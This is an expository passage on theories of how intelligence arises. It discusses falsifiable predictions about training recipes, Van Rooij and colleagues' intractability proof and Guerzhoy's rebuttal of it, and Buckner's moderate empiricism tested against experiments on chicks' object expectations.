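Critics can also say that the recipe view explains nothing when it is used to fit any result. If the chicks raised among teleporting objects had learned to expect teleportation, defenders of the view would have credited experience. The chicks didn't learn this, so defenders can credit architecture.

The charge is fair against the bare statement that abilities come from the ingredients, but not against predictions about which ingredient does what. The experiments on reversed facts and on tracking swaps both tested such predictions, and either prediction could have failed.

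The simple-recipe claim could be proven wrong through its prediction that learners without some built-in concept will keep improving as data and compute grow. The current-recipe claim could be proven wrong when its defenders forecast the results of a larger training run. A forecast that the next model's loss will be 1.80 is a much stricter test than a forecast that the model will be better, because it rules out nearly every other result.

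Forecasts of a model's loss are much more dependable than forecasts of what it will be able to do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes capability forecasts as substantially noisier. Post-training can also change a model's skills a great deal without adding to its pre-training compute, so forecasters can use it as an excuse when they are wrong. They could avoid this by specifying the test, the date and the permitted changes beforehand.

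Brains are the hardest case, because nobody can repeat a child's upbringing with only one ingredient changed. Raising chicks in controlled environments is about as close as researchers can get.

### Is human-like learning intractable?

One group of researchers argues that no practical recipe for human-like intelligence can rely on learning from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia only has to find a program, below some maximum length, that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance. The proof that this is intractable goes roughly as follows:

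1. Suppose a fast method exists for Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take a different puzzle, made of strings of zeros and ones with a label for each. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
3. Give the strings and labels to the fast method as though they were situations and human responses.
4. Test the resulting program on new strings, repeat this many times and keep the best result. If it clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.
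5. The fast method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow out of reach as the strings get longer, if a standard conjecture in computer science holds. So the fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system that engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy", which may seem human in casual tests but will be wrong in a vast number of situations.

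Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 3, as numbered here. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that also works on the puzzle's strings, which may look nothing like human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. The same proof would show that no network can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

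The proof also leaves out the learner's structure. No method can learn everything, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests, but a method with the right inductive bias may learn human behaviour easily. Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that including the written steps in the data may make the learning problem easier, and that without them the problem may be unnatural.

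This reply defeats the proof, but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. The fact that real data have short descriptions doesn't show this either, because in Hirahara's puzzle a short program can exist and still be practically impossible to find, like the key to a good code. The best evidence that learners can find the patterns in human behaviour is that they continue to find more of them.

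Van Rooij and colleagues also reject what they call makeism, the idea that building a mind is enough to explain it. They reject it partly because they think nobody can build one, but that claim depends on the flawed proof. The 50 image networks are a better reason to reject it, because D'Amour and colleagues built all of them from a recipe they knew completely and still had to run tests to discover how they differed.

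### Faculties without innate ideas

The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes explaining intelligence at a level between the recipe and the weights. In the 2023 book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, which holds that a mind has no innate ideas but can start with general-purpose faculties, such as perception, memory, attention, imagination and social understanding. For example, it might start with the ability to store experiences, but not with the concept of an object. Buckner argues that Locke and other empiricists also accepted inborn faculties, so it is a caricature to say they thought the mind starts as a completely blank slate.

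Engineers have built rough counterparts of some of these faculties. Transformers have a form of attention, and Dreamer 4 has a form of imagination, since it practises in a simulated world that it generates. We can describe what such parts do and how they work together without listing the weights. Such a description might be the short explanation that Lillicrap and Kording doubt we can find, because the faculties could be simple even if the knowledge they produce is complex.

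Moderate empiricism, like the recipe view, would be empty if its defenders could call anything inborn a general faculty. It has to rule out inborn knowledge of particular subjects, so an inborn expectation that objects persist would clearly contradict it. The chicks seem to have this expectation. An empiricist could reply that they learned it in the egg, from the waves of activity that cross the retina before hatching. Researchers could test this by suppressing the waves, checking that the chicks could still see normally, and then giving them the same task. If those chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, the waves couldn't explain the expectation.
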